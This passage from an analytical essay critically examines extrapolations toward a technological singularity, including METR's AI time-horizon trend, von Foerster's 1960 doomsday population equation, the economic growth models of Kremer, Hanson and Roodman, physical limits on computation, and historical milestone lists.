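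Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and let the difficulty of a task rise unevenly with its length. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, and their estimates of each AI's ability, plotted on a suitable scale, almost coincided with METR's points. The steady rise therefore seems real, but it may be a rise in ability that METR's method translates imperfectly into hours. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks that take weeks, which makes "a month-long task by 2027" a weaker prediction than the straight line on the chart suggests.

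Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025, and found that its halfway point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in hours or minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models, which have by far the longest horizons.

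A logistic curve can at most double after its halfway point. GPT-5, which came out two months after that point, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's January 2026 figures, so the ceiling should have been about seven hours. The simple logistic curve was wrong within a few months of the last data point in the fit, when Claude Mythos reached a horizon more than twice that ceiling.

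Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training that gets a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. They estimate the halfway points at November 2024 and June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's chart stops two months before the curves separate, so it can't be used to choose between them. The researchers say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they say continued exponential growth is also plausible.

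### Counting systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reached a more confident conclusion from different data. They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. In their fit, the third wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040. They conclude that the singularity is unlikely to come in the foreseeable future unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a new wave.

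Their model fits the past closely, with an R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential. But a high R² is easier to reach here because each logistic curve adds three adjustable numbers and a running total is smooth. They also tried the log-periodic power law, a formula that economists use for financial bubbles and that breaks down at a finite date. It scored 0.9995, although its average percentage error was larger. Two formulas that imply very different futures therefore have nearly the same R² on the same record.

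Progress since 2023 does little to test this forecast, because on the fitted curve the deep-learning wave is still adding new systems at about 94 per cent of its peak speed in late 2026. The speed falls to 68 per cent in 2030 and 30 per cent in 2035, so a clear test using the number of systems is still years away.

Jin and colleagues also fitted logistic curves to the number of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv, and one of these curves has already proved too low. The curve for papers on language levels off at a total of about 34,000, which implied only about 14,000 more after 2023, but researchers have since posted more than that.

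More importantly, a count of systems or papers doesn't measure what AI can do. Researchers could publish the same number of systems every year, each twice as capable as the last. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of capability. It gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142 in December 2024 and GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167. The index rose faster in the second interval than in the first, so it shows no slowdown since the supposed peak, but less than two years of data is too little to rule one out.

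### What keeps a trend going?

Moore's law lasted as long as it did partly because chipmakers put more and more people to work on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They write the growth rate as

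growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or nearly 7 per cent a year.

The exponential growth in chip density therefore depended on exponential growth in research effort. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, and their productivity depended on how far chips had already come, density would have risen about 80-fold over the next 20 years instead of about 1,000-fold. Each doubling would have taken longer than the one before. Research effort can't grow by 7 per cent a year indefinitely if people have to do all the work, though AI systems might do some of it.

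Kurzweil can reply that these figures describe one technology near the end of its S-curve. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. He rejected the comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. In his view, a technology's main resources are the knowledge it has already produced and human ingenuity, and neither runs out in the same way.

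Chips in 2019 still had features dozens of atoms wide, and makers still printed them by lithography. But computing also gained from changes other than shrinking, such as graphics processors and stacked memory, which gives Kurzweil's reply some support. However, each further improvement seems to take more research. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in farming and medicine too, so the decline isn't due only to the chip industry's age.

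Whether a series of S-curves produces an exponential also depends on how they combine. Ge and colleagues prove that growth slows in steps when several equal S-curves with evenly spaced halfway points multiply one another. With five curves, the product's percentage growth rate starts at five times that of any one curve alone, then drops by about a fifth of its starting value each time a curve levels off, until growth stops. The rate stays steady only if inventors start a new S-curve for every one that ends, and the new one multiplies capability by as much as the old one did.

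Jin and colleagues add the curves together, so each new one must be much larger than the last to sustain an exponential trend. Their three waves have ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. A fourth wave as large in proportion would make the whole record look explosive, and they expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out. They therefore disagree with Kurzweil mostly about when the next S-curve will begin, and neither three waves of AI nor five generations of computing machinery are enough to predict that.

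Hardware can also keep improving exponentially while results improve slowly. If each item added to a problem doubles the work needed to solve it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. Walsh lists this among the reasons a singularity may never come, along with ordinary diminishing returns. He points out that if an AI's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the AI can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

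*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the mathematical results behind the first objection usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people seldom need. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities quickly becomes intractable as the number of cities grows, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. This reply works where an approximate solution is enough, but some obstacles to better technology may not allow one. Only measurements of actual progress can answer the point about diminishing returns.

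### What do the laws of physics allow?

Kurzweil's longest projection goes far beyond what ordinary computers could do with all the Sun's energy. In 2008 he estimated that the world's machines together performed about 10¹⁷ calculations a second at the end of the twentieth century, and he expected them to reach about 10⁶⁹ by the end of the twenty-first.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, the same minimum that would draw Ćirković and Bradbury's civilisations to the cold. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so its whole output could pay for

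3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷

erasures a second. If each calculation erases at least one bit, Kurzweil's figure is too high by about 22 orders of magnitude. Running the computers at 3 degrees above absolute zero would gain only two of them. Even all the starlight in the galaxy would leave a gap of 11 or 12, and light from most of the galaxy takes thousands of years to get here.

If computing followed the curve that Kurzweil fitted in a 2001 essay, with total spending in the tens of trillions of dollars, it would reach the Sun's limit around 2070 and cross the remaining 22 orders of magnitude in the 30 years after that. Yet he wrote in the same essay that his models would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century.

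He has one possible way around Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information, because a computer need not erase any. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the lost information ends up as heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done reversibly by computing the answer, copying it, and then running the machine backwards to clear its working memory.

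Reversible computing takes more memory or more steps, and the machine has to run slowly because losses similar to friction increase with speed. Correcting errors also erases bits. To reach 10⁶⁹ calculations a second on the Sun's energy, a computer could erase only about one bit per 10²² calculations, and nobody knows how to build such a computer.

Other physical limits are less restrictive. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if all its mass became energy. At that rate Kurzweil's total would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, the mass of a large asteroid. Known physics doesn't strictly rule that out, but a trend in chip prices is not evidence that anyone will build a computer that massive.

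Landauer's limit is no argument against a singularity at nearer dates, such as 2029 or 2045. According to Walsh, the number of computations per joule has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. A graphics card from 2023 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second using about 320 watts, or roughly 10¹² operations per joule. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, efficiency could still rise about 300,000-fold before reaching the limit. That is 18 doublings, which would take 29 years at the historical rate, until the early 2050s.

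### Why present growth must be brief

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in *This Can't Go On* (2021). World output has grown by a few per cent a year for only a couple of centuries. If it grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would multiply by

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth can't continue at the present rate for that long, even though the period is shorter than the time since farming began. Growth might slow down, end in a collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner, but in each case we live in an unusual period. He is responding to people who consider steady growth normal and a singularity a wild departure from it.

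One objection is that economic output measures value, which doesn't have to grow in proportion to the matter used. People already pay for music and software, which use very little matter. Economic output could therefore keep growing for much longer than steel or electricity production, but it is hard to see how a single atom could provide more of anything people want than the entire present economy does. Energy would run short much earlier. If energy use also grew by 2 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's total power output in about 1,500 years.

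Karnofsky's argument is convincing about the long run but, for much the same reason as the cosmic timescale, gives no date. Another thousand years of 2 per cent growth would multiply output by about 400 million, which his comparison with the number of atoms would not rule out. Faster trends would reach such a limit sooner. A quantity that doubles every two years, as the number of components on a chip did, grows by a factor of 10⁷⁰ in about 465 years, and one that doubles every 196 days takes about 125 years.

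## Does the growth of population and output point to a date?

In 1960, three researchers fitted world population to a curve that goes to infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. A similar curve for world output goes to infinity around 2047, but neither population nor output has grown at an accelerating rate since about the 1960s. Researchers also disagree about whether either ever followed a single curve.

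### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces a logistic curve. They suspected that people are an exception. Because people communicate, they can form coalitions and act together against nature, so a larger population may be better at surviving than a smaller one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

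dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a date T:

N = K / (T − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The calculated date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 is a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. But the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so von Foerster and his colleagues could have picked any day between 2021 and 2032.

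On this curve, each extra billion people adds about half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate, and population doubles in about half the time left before T. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives 0.50.) For 1960, the remaining time is 66.87 years, and

1.79 × 10¹¹ / 66.87^0.99 ≈ 2.8 billion

There were actually about 3 billion people that year.

Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own position was much better because they had to extend the curve only 4 per cent beyond their data. That extension is short in years, but the formula requires population to double infinitely many times within it, and population had doubled only about five times in the two millennia of data.

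They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### How long did the curve hold?

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
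|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

For three decades there were more people than the doomsday curve predicted. Population began to fall below the curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says the formula had until then done better than most demographers' forecasts.

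The growth rates show the failure much sooner. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper, and by the mid-1970s it had fallen to the rate that the formula required. After that, the growth rate kept falling, while the formula required it to rise every year. Kendiukhov cites studies that put the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970. Population stayed above the curve for another twenty years because earlier growth had put it ahead, and textbook authors went on citing the equation at face value into the 1980s. Anyone testing such a forecast should therefore check whether the doubling time is still shrinking, because the quantity itself may match the forecast for decades after the trend has broken.

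### Why it failed

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper at once. *Science* printed letters that called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster and his students defended their mathematics in reply.

The critics were clearly right that population could not follow the curve to its end. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev points out that women can have only so many children. Even populations with very large families and good health care have rarely grown by more than about 4 per cent a year without immigration. The growth rate given by the formula passes that level in 2002. By May 2025 the formula requires population to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

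But such a limit gives only the latest date at which the curve can fail. It failed about thirty years before 2002, while the world was still far below the biological maximum. Ediev explains that the acceleration of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent, so this source of faster growth runs out. At the same time, people began to want smaller families, and surveys now find that people almost everywhere want about two children.

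Von Foerster and his students had proposed much the same thing in their paper, a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments used coercion, including forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but birth rates also fell in most countries without coercion.

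It is uncertain how seriously von Foerster meant the date. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and that he wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper is also conditional, saying that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". Pielke argues in *Doomsday Friday* (2026) that, read this way, the paper showed that the trend could not continue for another century, and it didn't. This is a fair defence of von Foerster, but it doesn't support using the same method to predict a real date.

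On the day, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that many laughed at the prediction, but they also discussed whether warnings can prevent the disasters they describe. Shortly before, the economist Javier Birchenall had written in *Science* that von Foerster used valid mathematics but mistook a temporary demographic change for a timeless law. Birchenall applied the same caution to AI, writing that its present rate of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

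### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation of why a growth curve could fit for centuries and then fail within a few years comes from the economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He combined two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that people multiply until income per person falls to a subsistence level, so the size of the population depends on how many people technology can feed. The second is that everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, which others can then copy for free, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas.

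Let A be the level of technology and P the population, with a fixed amount of land. Output is A · P^α, where α is less than 1 because each additional person on the same land adds less than the one before. If income per person stays at the subsistence level y, then

P = (A/y)^(1/(1 − α))

The second assumption makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population:

(dA/dt) / A = g · P

Combining the two gives

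(dP/dt) / P = g · P / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is almost exactly the rule that von Foerster's data had suggested. If each person instead adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, each person's percentage contribution shrinks as technology improves. The growth rate of population is then proportional to P^α, which still rises as population grows, so population still reaches infinity at a finite date.

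Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve to ancient history. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have had the best technology and the densest population when Europeans reconnected them around 1500. Kremer's figures for 1500 are about 5 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a very small island between Australia and Tasmania, had died out. The ranking fits his theory, but a handful of regions can't prove it. The Old World also had more plants and animals that people could farm, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

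Kremer's theory can also explain why the acceleration stopped. Technology eventually improved faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose above subsistence. As people became richer, they chose to have fewer children, which ended the feedback from output to population long before food or space ran out. Since then, new ideas have mostly made people richer instead of more numerous, and a richer population does not automatically have more inventors.

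If Kremer is right, the date in von Foerster's equation depended on families continuing to turn extra food into extra children, and nothing in the 24 estimates showed when they would stop. The loop could start again if AI systems took over research, because their owners could spend extra output on more AI systems. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

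### Growth in steps

Economic output measures growth better than population does when people get richer without becoming more numerous. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth described estimates of world output over the past two million years well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

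The last figure, 6.3 years, is the doubling time at industry's full speed. The world economy has never doubled that quickly, which would take growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. Growth has rarely exceeded 5 per cent. In Hanson's model, the economy is still some way from full speed because industry complements farming rather than simply replacing it, which makes the transition slow.

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode appeared and the jump was of similar size, the economy would double every

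6.3 years / 250 ≈ 9 days, or 6.3 years / 140 ≈ 16 days

Hanson noted that each earlier mode of growth had multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over, and that the industrial mode was approaching the same multiple. He concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

"Weakly" is the right word, because the pattern consists of two transitions. Even if it holds, the date is vague. World output has grown roughly 200-fold since 1700, so if "a few hundred" means 200, the next mode is due now. If it means 500, the economy must double another 1.3 times, which would take about 30 years at 3 per cent growth. The speed of the new mode is just as uncertain. Growth of 3 per cent implies a doubling time of about 23 years, and applying the same two speed-up ratios to that figure gives a new doubling time of one to two months instead of one to two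 weeks.

Hanson's exponentials set no date by themselves, and the next mode would need a cause of its own, as farming and industry did.

### One curve with random shocks

The economist David Roodman treats the same history as a single accelerating process. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model makes the growth rate depend on the level of output, Y:

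growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s, B and δ are constants. A positive B makes growth faster than exponential, but Roodman did not assume that B was positive. For any set of constants, the model gives the probability of moving from one historical estimate of output to the next, and he chose the set that made the whole record most probable. His estimate of B was roughly 0.5, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 40 per cent.

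Roodman's model improves on von Foerster's equation by including shocks. A smooth hyperbola can't account for a plague or an industrial revolution. Roodman's model allows for irregular growth and can be used to measure how surprising each period is. It also produces a range of possible futures instead of a single date. Starting from output in 2019, almost all of them eventually reach infinity, and half do so by 2047.

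Roodman suggested that this result shows what would follow if the long-run pattern continued, and that it is a sign of instability. He did not take it as a forecast that output will become infinite, which he considers impossible. An economy that can explode may also collapse, and his model could produce a collapse when he added natural resources that people use up. He also reported that the model fits the past two centuries rather badly, because growth was surprisingly fast for the size of the economy in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow in recent decades.

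The recent slowness has a large effect on the date. Without the shocks and the small constant δ, the time left until infinity is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

If B is 0.5, a wait of 28 years from 2019, to 2047, implies that the economy was growing by about 7 per cent a year. It was actually growing by about 3 per cent, which gives a wait of 67 years and a date of 2086. The model gives the earlier date because it treats each period's shock as independent of the last. In effect, it assumes that several slow decades were due to chance and that growth will return at once to the rate it predicts for an economy of this size. If the slowdown has a lasting cause, such as smaller families, 2047 is much too early even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

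Random shocks also limit how precise any such date can become. Li and colleagues studied a related model in which AI research speeds itself up through discoveries at random times. Even if an observer knows all the model's constants, the uncertainty about the remaining time, as a share of that time, does not shrink as the explosion approaches. In practice nobody knows the constants, which makes the date more uncertain.

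### How good are the ancient data?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether there is a long-run pattern to extrapolate. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but estimates for earlier periods are mostly guesses.

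The problem affects output as well as population. Nobody recorded world output in 3000 BC, so economic historians usually estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at income per person, which they assume was close to subsistence. Roodman's early output figures are therefore largely population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income, and Kremer's and Hanson's early data have the same weakness.

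The US Census Bureau's collection of published estimates of world population gives a sense of how much this matters. The estimates range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC, 170 to 400 million for AD 1, 425 to 540 million for 1500, 0.8 to 1.1 billion for 1800 and 1.55 to 1.76 billion for 1900. The table shows the slowest and fastest average growth that these ranges allow, along with the growth on von Foerster's curve.

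| Period | Slowest yearly growth | Fastest yearly growth | 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.28% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.32% | 0.77% | 0.58% |

From AD 1 to 1500, population may have grown faster than in the previous ten thousand years, at the same rate, or hardly at all, so these figures can't show an acceleration in that period. The ranges of estimated growth rates after 1500 don't overlap with the earlier ones, so the later acceleration is real.

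Von Foerster's formula gives populations within the range of modern estimates only after 1500. For AD 1 it gives about 95 million people, little more than half the lowest modern estimate. He and his students reported a 7 per cent deviation, which measured how closely the curve fitted the estimates they had found, not whether those estimates were right.

Garfinkel's alternative is that growth sped up in separate transitions, the rise of farming and later of industry, each with its own causes. Before farming, the human population took hundreds of thousands of years to reach a few million, so its average growth rate must have been far below even the lowest figure in the table. Growth may have been roughly steady for most of the time between the two transitions. This account is close to Hanson's, but Garfinkel doubts that two transitions allow us to predict a third.

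### What the defenders reply

People who favour a single curve can accept that the ancient data are poor, and their best reply is to point to a mechanism as well as the fit. More people almost certainly produced more ideas, and before modern times better technology almost certainly fed more people. If both are true, growth should have tended to accelerate, whether or not the records show it. Kremer's comparison of separated regions supports this without using estimates of ancient growth rates.

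They can also say that hyperbolic growth with random shocks produces long flat stretches and sudden jumps, so two visible transitions don't count against it. This is true, but it makes the theory harder to test. Shocks large enough to explain fifteen centuries of little or no acceleration could also hide a steady trend, a series of steps or almost anything else in a record this short.

I think the mechanism is worth keeping because it explains why growth was faster in 1900 than in 1000, but it isn't enough to give a date. The date depends on exactly how strongly growth responded to population, and measuring that requires the ancient data. It also depends on whether the feedback loop still works, and for population it no longer does.

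Better archaeology could settle part of the dispute. On von Foerster's 1960 curve, population grew 3.8-fold between AD 1 and 1500. If it had kept growing at about 0.04 per cent a year, the middle of the range for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown only 1.8-fold. Historians would need to know the true ratio to within about 40 per cent to tell these apart, and present estimates range from 1.1 to 3.2. That whole range is already too low for von Foerster's curve, though not for a hyperbola with random shocks. Garfinkel looked at newer archaeological evidence, such as counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which rise and fall with population. Such counts don't depend on historians' guesses, but older remains are more likely to have perished, which makes past growth look faster than it was.

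More archaeological evidence cannot show whether a third transition is coming, because there would still be only two earlier ones. Future growth rates will be a better test of Roodman's curve than of Hanson's steps. If the world economy is still growing by 3 per cent a year in the 2040s, an explosion in 2047 will be very hard to believe. But Hanson's next growth mode could still be about to begin, since on his account growth may stay at its old rate until shortly before the change.

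## Do lists of historical milestones show acceleration?

On most lists of the great events in history, the gaps between events shrink from billions of years at the start to a few decades at the end. If they keep shrinking in the same way, they will reach zero within the next few decades. But someone who knows the recent past in more detail than the distant past would produce the same pattern even if history had never accelerated, so these lists are weak evidence for any particular date for the singularity.

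Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay on accelerating returns that the first steps of evolution took billions of years, and early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By AD 1000, he wrote, a major change took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he charted this pattern with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. The events fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies by ten.

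One of these charts uses 28 milestones that Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, published in 2002. He compiled them from thirteen sources by grouping events close together in time and averaging their dates. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) reprints the list, which runs from the Big Bang through multicellular life, stone tools, farming and printing to the internet and the human genome, both dated 1995.

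Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. The curve that fitted Modis's dates best was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. This gives about one milestone a century in 1829, one a millennium in AD 29, and infinitely many in 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a similar list, from the origin of life to the information revolution, and Korotayev's fit to that one reaches infinity in 2027.

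Korotayev points out that the curve is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. If Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time for the rate of progress had held since 1001, a change that took three years in 2001 would have taken 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ years in 1001, far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil avoids this by adding that the acceleration itself speeds up. On Korotayev's curve, the rate took about 500 years to double from 1001 and 14 years from 2001.

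### A steady history gives the same line

Suppose that one event worth recording happened every year for the past million years, with no acceleration at all. A historian with room for twenty events picks one from a million years ago, one from 500,000 years ago, one from 250,000 years ago, and so on, halving the age each time. For an event of age a,

gap = a − a/2 = a/2, so rate = 2/a

This is Korotayev's formula with the constant rounded to 2, except that ages count back from the historian's own time instead of from 2029. The line on the logarithmic chart is perfectly straight. If each milestone's age is 1/r of the one before, the gap between a milestone of age a and the next is a(1 − 1/r), so a longer or shorter list changes the constant but not the slope. The constant is about 2 mainly because Modis's list has roughly three milestones for every power of ten in age.

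The table shows how closely his dates follow this rule.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of time to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.48 |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| First cities | 11,000 | 6,100 | 0.55 |
| Writing, the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
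| Printing, Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 0.56 |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 0.49 |
| Transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.57 |

The high R² is much less impressive than it looks, because dates drawn at random over the same range, with an average of three per power of ten, would typically give an R² of about 0.97. Averaging nearby events makes the spacing even more regular. For a newer version of the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) sorts events into time bins that widen in proportion to their age. For the most important events, he then uses the average date in each bin as one milestone. With one milestone per bin, the gaps are bound to grow roughly in proportion to age.

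Compilers of milestone lists are likely to favor recent events, because older evidence is more likely to have perished and textbooks give the last century more pages than any century of the Stone Age. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that, as a general rule, people and societies give equal memory to intervals that double in length as they go back in time. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get as much space as the period between four and eight.

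Schmidhuber had made such a list himself. It starts when modern humans began to spread from Africa, about 41,000 years before 2040 (512 lifetimes of 80 years), and halves the remaining time at each step. He warned that he may have noticed patterns that fit because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the singularity. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who counted printing in Europe (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The next gaps would be 12 years, 6 years and so on, and the dates would converge on 1540.

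Modis has made the same objection to his own data. In a 2012 book chapter, he wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He now replies that people don't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for many to have been forgotten.

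This reply deals with forgetting but not with uneven standards. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and then assumes that all milestones are equally important. The complexity each milestone adds therefore equals a constant divided by that time, so his complexity curve is calculated from the dates alone. If the origin of multicellular life mattered more than the internet, the curve is wrong, and there is no separate measurement to check it against.

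Modis also finds that complexity peaks within the lifetimes of the baby boomers, and he wonders whether it is serendipity that so many people lived through such complex years. A simpler explanation is that people who lived through those years helped compile the lists and more readily remembered events from their own lifetimes.

None of this shows that history moved at a steady pace. For example, the long lull in stone tool development after the first hand axes is well documented. But the evidence for acceleration comes from detailed records like those of stone tools, and a straight line through a few chosen dates adds little to it.

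### How independent are the lists?

Korotayev's main reply is that Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva worked from different sources, without knowing of each other, and still arrived at dates two years apart. He confirmed this with both men. This rules out copying but not a shared bias, since both worked around the year 2000 and relied on modern science and history. At least 15 of Panov's 20 events have a close counterpart on Modis's list, including the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first tools, farming, the fall of Rome, printing and steam power.

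Modis's newer list is even less independent. He reused three of the old sources and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which was trained on the same kind of books. Four scientists proposed further events after seeing the list he had already made.

The agreement on the late 2020s also depends on the fitting method. Korotayev's slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017) date a "Panov–Diakonov" singularity to 2004. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) reports that a series of economic and social turning points in Western civilisation since the Neolithic converges on 2080, give or take 30 years.

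*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) refits the lists of Modis and Panov and gets singularity dates of 2058 (give or take about 18 years) and 2016 (give or take about 3). The 2058 date seems to be based on a mistake. Modis counts back from 2000, but the paper uses his numbers as if they counted back from 2020, which puts the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves 2058 to 2038, but the dates from the two lists are still about two decades apart instead of two years.

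Another defence links the milestones to world population. Korotayev (2022) cites a finding that population grew by a similar factor, about 2.8, between successive revolutions in the human era of Panov's list. This would be good evidence if the early population figures were reliable. But equal factors would follow automatically if population grew hyperbolically and the list's compiler spaced events evenly on a logarithmic scale.

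A better test would use lists from different centuries. If the acceleration is real, lists that scholars drew up in 1800 and 1900 should also converge around 2030. If it appears only because people remember recent events better, each list should converge soon after it was written.

### New inventions from old ones

Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism that could produce real acceleration. They assume that new things arise when people, or nature, combine things that already exist. Let M be the number of milestones so far. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with M, so

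dM/dt = ν · e^(βM)

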